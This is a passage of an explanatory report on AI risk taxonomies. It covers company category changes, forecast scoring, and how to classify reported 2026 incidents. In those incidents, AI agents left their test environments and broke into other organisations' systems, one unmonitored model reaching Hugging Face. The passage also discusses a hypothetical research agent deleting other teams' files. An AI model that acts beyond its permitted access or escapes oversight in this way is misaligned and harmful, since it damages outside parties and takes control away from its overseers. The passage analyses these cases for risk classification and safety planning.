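With thousands of cases, the laboratory could reclassify a random sample from each old category. If a category held 400 cases and 25 of 100 sampled cases moved, about 100 of the 400 would be expected to move, with a 95% range of roughly 70 to 130. A language model could reclassify every case cheaply, but people should still check a sample, since the model may apply the new rule differently from the raters.

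No table can reclassify an old case if its logs lack the information the new version requires. If version 2.0 classifies cases by whether the agent could see who owned a file, and the logs from the first six months don't record that, the cases from those months have to go under "not enough information".

### How AI companies changed their categories

AI companies also revise their categories. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its tracked categories because the risk didn't meet its criteria. That September, Google DeepMind added a related category, harmful manipulation, to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It was concerned about people misusing a model to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, on a scale that could do severe harm, and said the addition put its research on manipulation into practice.

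The two companies had access to much the same public evidence, so their decisions probably differed mostly because their admission rules did. OpenAI handled persuasion through its usage rules, while Google DeepMind wanted a capability threshold that would trigger tests and safeguards. Neither decision is much evidence of whether models had become better or worse at manipulating people that year.

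OpenAI's change also ended the series of persuasion ratings in its system cards, which had let readers compare one model with the next. A company that retires a category should still run the old tests on a few later models to check whether its reason for retiring the category still holds.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a category for capabilities to keep investigating without setting a threshold. It put cyber operations there, while weapons and automated AI research had thresholds. OpenAI's research categories serve a similar purpose. A category like this is useful only if somebody has to review it by a certain date.

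OpenAI still tracked the same three categories in November 2026, even though the Hugging Face breach had prompted it to start rewriting its safety rules.

### Where the 2026 break-ins belong

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and reached other organisations' systems. Several earlier taxonomies had somewhere to put such a case, but they would have put it in different places:

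| Scheme | Nearest place | What fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Landwehr and colleagues, 1994 | A flaw in the test environment or in the system the agent entered | The agent's own part in the break-in |
| Weidinger and colleagues, 2022 | Malicious uses, which include help with cyberattacks | The area assumes a person who means harm |
| MIT AI Risk Repository, 2024 | AI systems that pursue their own goals, or AI systems with dangerous capabilities | The coder has to choose one |
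| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Cybersecurity | The category mainly concerns what a model can do, rather than what it does unasked |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Cyber offence and loss of control | Both apply |

People could disagree about whether to call such a break-in misuse, malfunction, cyber risk or loss of control, because the four labels answer different questions. Misuse depends on whether a person wanted the harm, so it doesn't cover an agent that leaves its test without anyone asking it to. Malfunction depends on what the developers meant the agent to do, so an agent that breaks into the wrong company has malfunctioned even if every program ran correctly. Cyber risk describes the method. Loss of control depends on whether people could see what the agent was doing and stop it, which is a matter of degree.

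Cyber risk and loss of control seem the most useful labels for such a break-in. It should have both, because better isolation would address the first and better monitoring the second. With only one label, one company could report the break-in as a security incident and another as an alignment failure, so their totals for either category would not be very informative.

Under the laboratory's rules, the category depends on what the agent knew. If it mistook an outside machine for part of the exercise and would have stopped had it known, the case is an error in execution. If it would have continued even knowing the machine was outside the exercise, it pursued the wrong objective. Testers could check by labelling the permitted machines clearly and running the exercise again.

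The break-ins also show a gap in the laboratory's taxonomy. Its statement covers the agent and the accounts, tools and storage it uses, but all the scenarios take place during real work. When testers fill the disk on a copy of the cluster or plant instructions in a dataset, they are running the same agent, possibly with less monitoring. The laboratory should add the test environment to the statement and write scenarios for it before the tests begin.

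Having a category is not the same as being prepared. OpenAI was already tracking cybersecurity when its unmonitored model broke into Hugging Face.

### Checking a 2022 list against later events

The 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues is a good list to check because it marked which risks were only anticipated. One anticipated risk was that false information, for example about medicine or law, would cause material harm. This clearly happened in June 2023, when a New York judge fined two lawyers who had cited court cases that ChatGPT had invented.

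Fraud was another anticipated risk, and together with scams and targeted manipulation it now makes up a sizeable share of the AI Incident Database. This prediction is less clearly confirmed, because the list was about language models and some of those crimes, such as the one against immigrants in Canada, used fake video. Whether they count depends on how strictly one reads the prediction.

The list also misses two important hazards. It has no entry for planted instructions, although someone had already proposed one to CWE by March 2023. Nor does it have an obvious place for a model that causes harm through actions nobody asked for. The MIT repository's coders started from the list's six areas and had to add a seventh, which includes AI systems that pursue their own goals.

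This shortcoming is largely understandable, because most language models in 2022 produced text for a person to read, and few could run commands. The list covered the hazards of that capability fairly well but those of the next one poorly. The laboratory should expect the same of its own list, and repeat its search for hazards whenever the agent gets a new tool or a much better model, even if no incident has occurred.

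### Why broad categories score well

A check like this favours vague lists. "Malicious use" was almost certain to occur with any popular technology, so a forecaster who listed only that would have a perfect record.

A forecaster who names a broad category looks much better than one who names a narrow category, even if both know the same amount. If a category covers a share *q* of all possible incidents, the chance that at least one of *n* independent incidents falls into it is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. After 50 incidents, that chance is about 92% (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) for a category that covers 5% of possible incidents and about 22% for one that covers 0.5%.

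Counting only the hits also favors long lists, which will contain more of them. The laboratory should also count the incidents that were missing from the list, and the entries that described an incident closely enough for somebody to have prevented it. The last count is the most demanding and probably matters most to the head of the laboratory.

It helps to fix the prediction before the events. A prediction for the research agent could look like this:

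> There is a 30% probability that the agent will delete or try to delete at least one file that belongs to another team during its first 100 unattended runs. An attempt counts even if the cluster blocks it, but deletions ordered by a researcher are excluded. Within a week of the last run, the cluster's administrator, who did not write this prediction, will check the logs and decide whether it came true.

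The prediction has to count refused attempts as well as successful deletions because the laboratory is trying to prevent the harm. If it counts only successful deletions and the administrator withdraws the permission, a sound prediction will look wrong because the fix worked.

After the runs, the laboratory can score each prediction by squaring the difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. This is the Brier score, and lower is better. The prediction above would score (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the agent tried such a deletion and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 if it didn't. Someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25, so the laboratory's predictions should at least average less than that.

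Beating 0.25 is easy if most of the predictions are safe ones, such as a 1% chance that the agent will break into a bank. A better test is to compare the forecasts of someone using the taxonomy with those of a colleague who knows about older scheduled jobs on the cluster but hasn't seen the taxonomy. Both people should give probabilities for the same list of events, and somebody should store the forecasts where nobody can change them before the first run.
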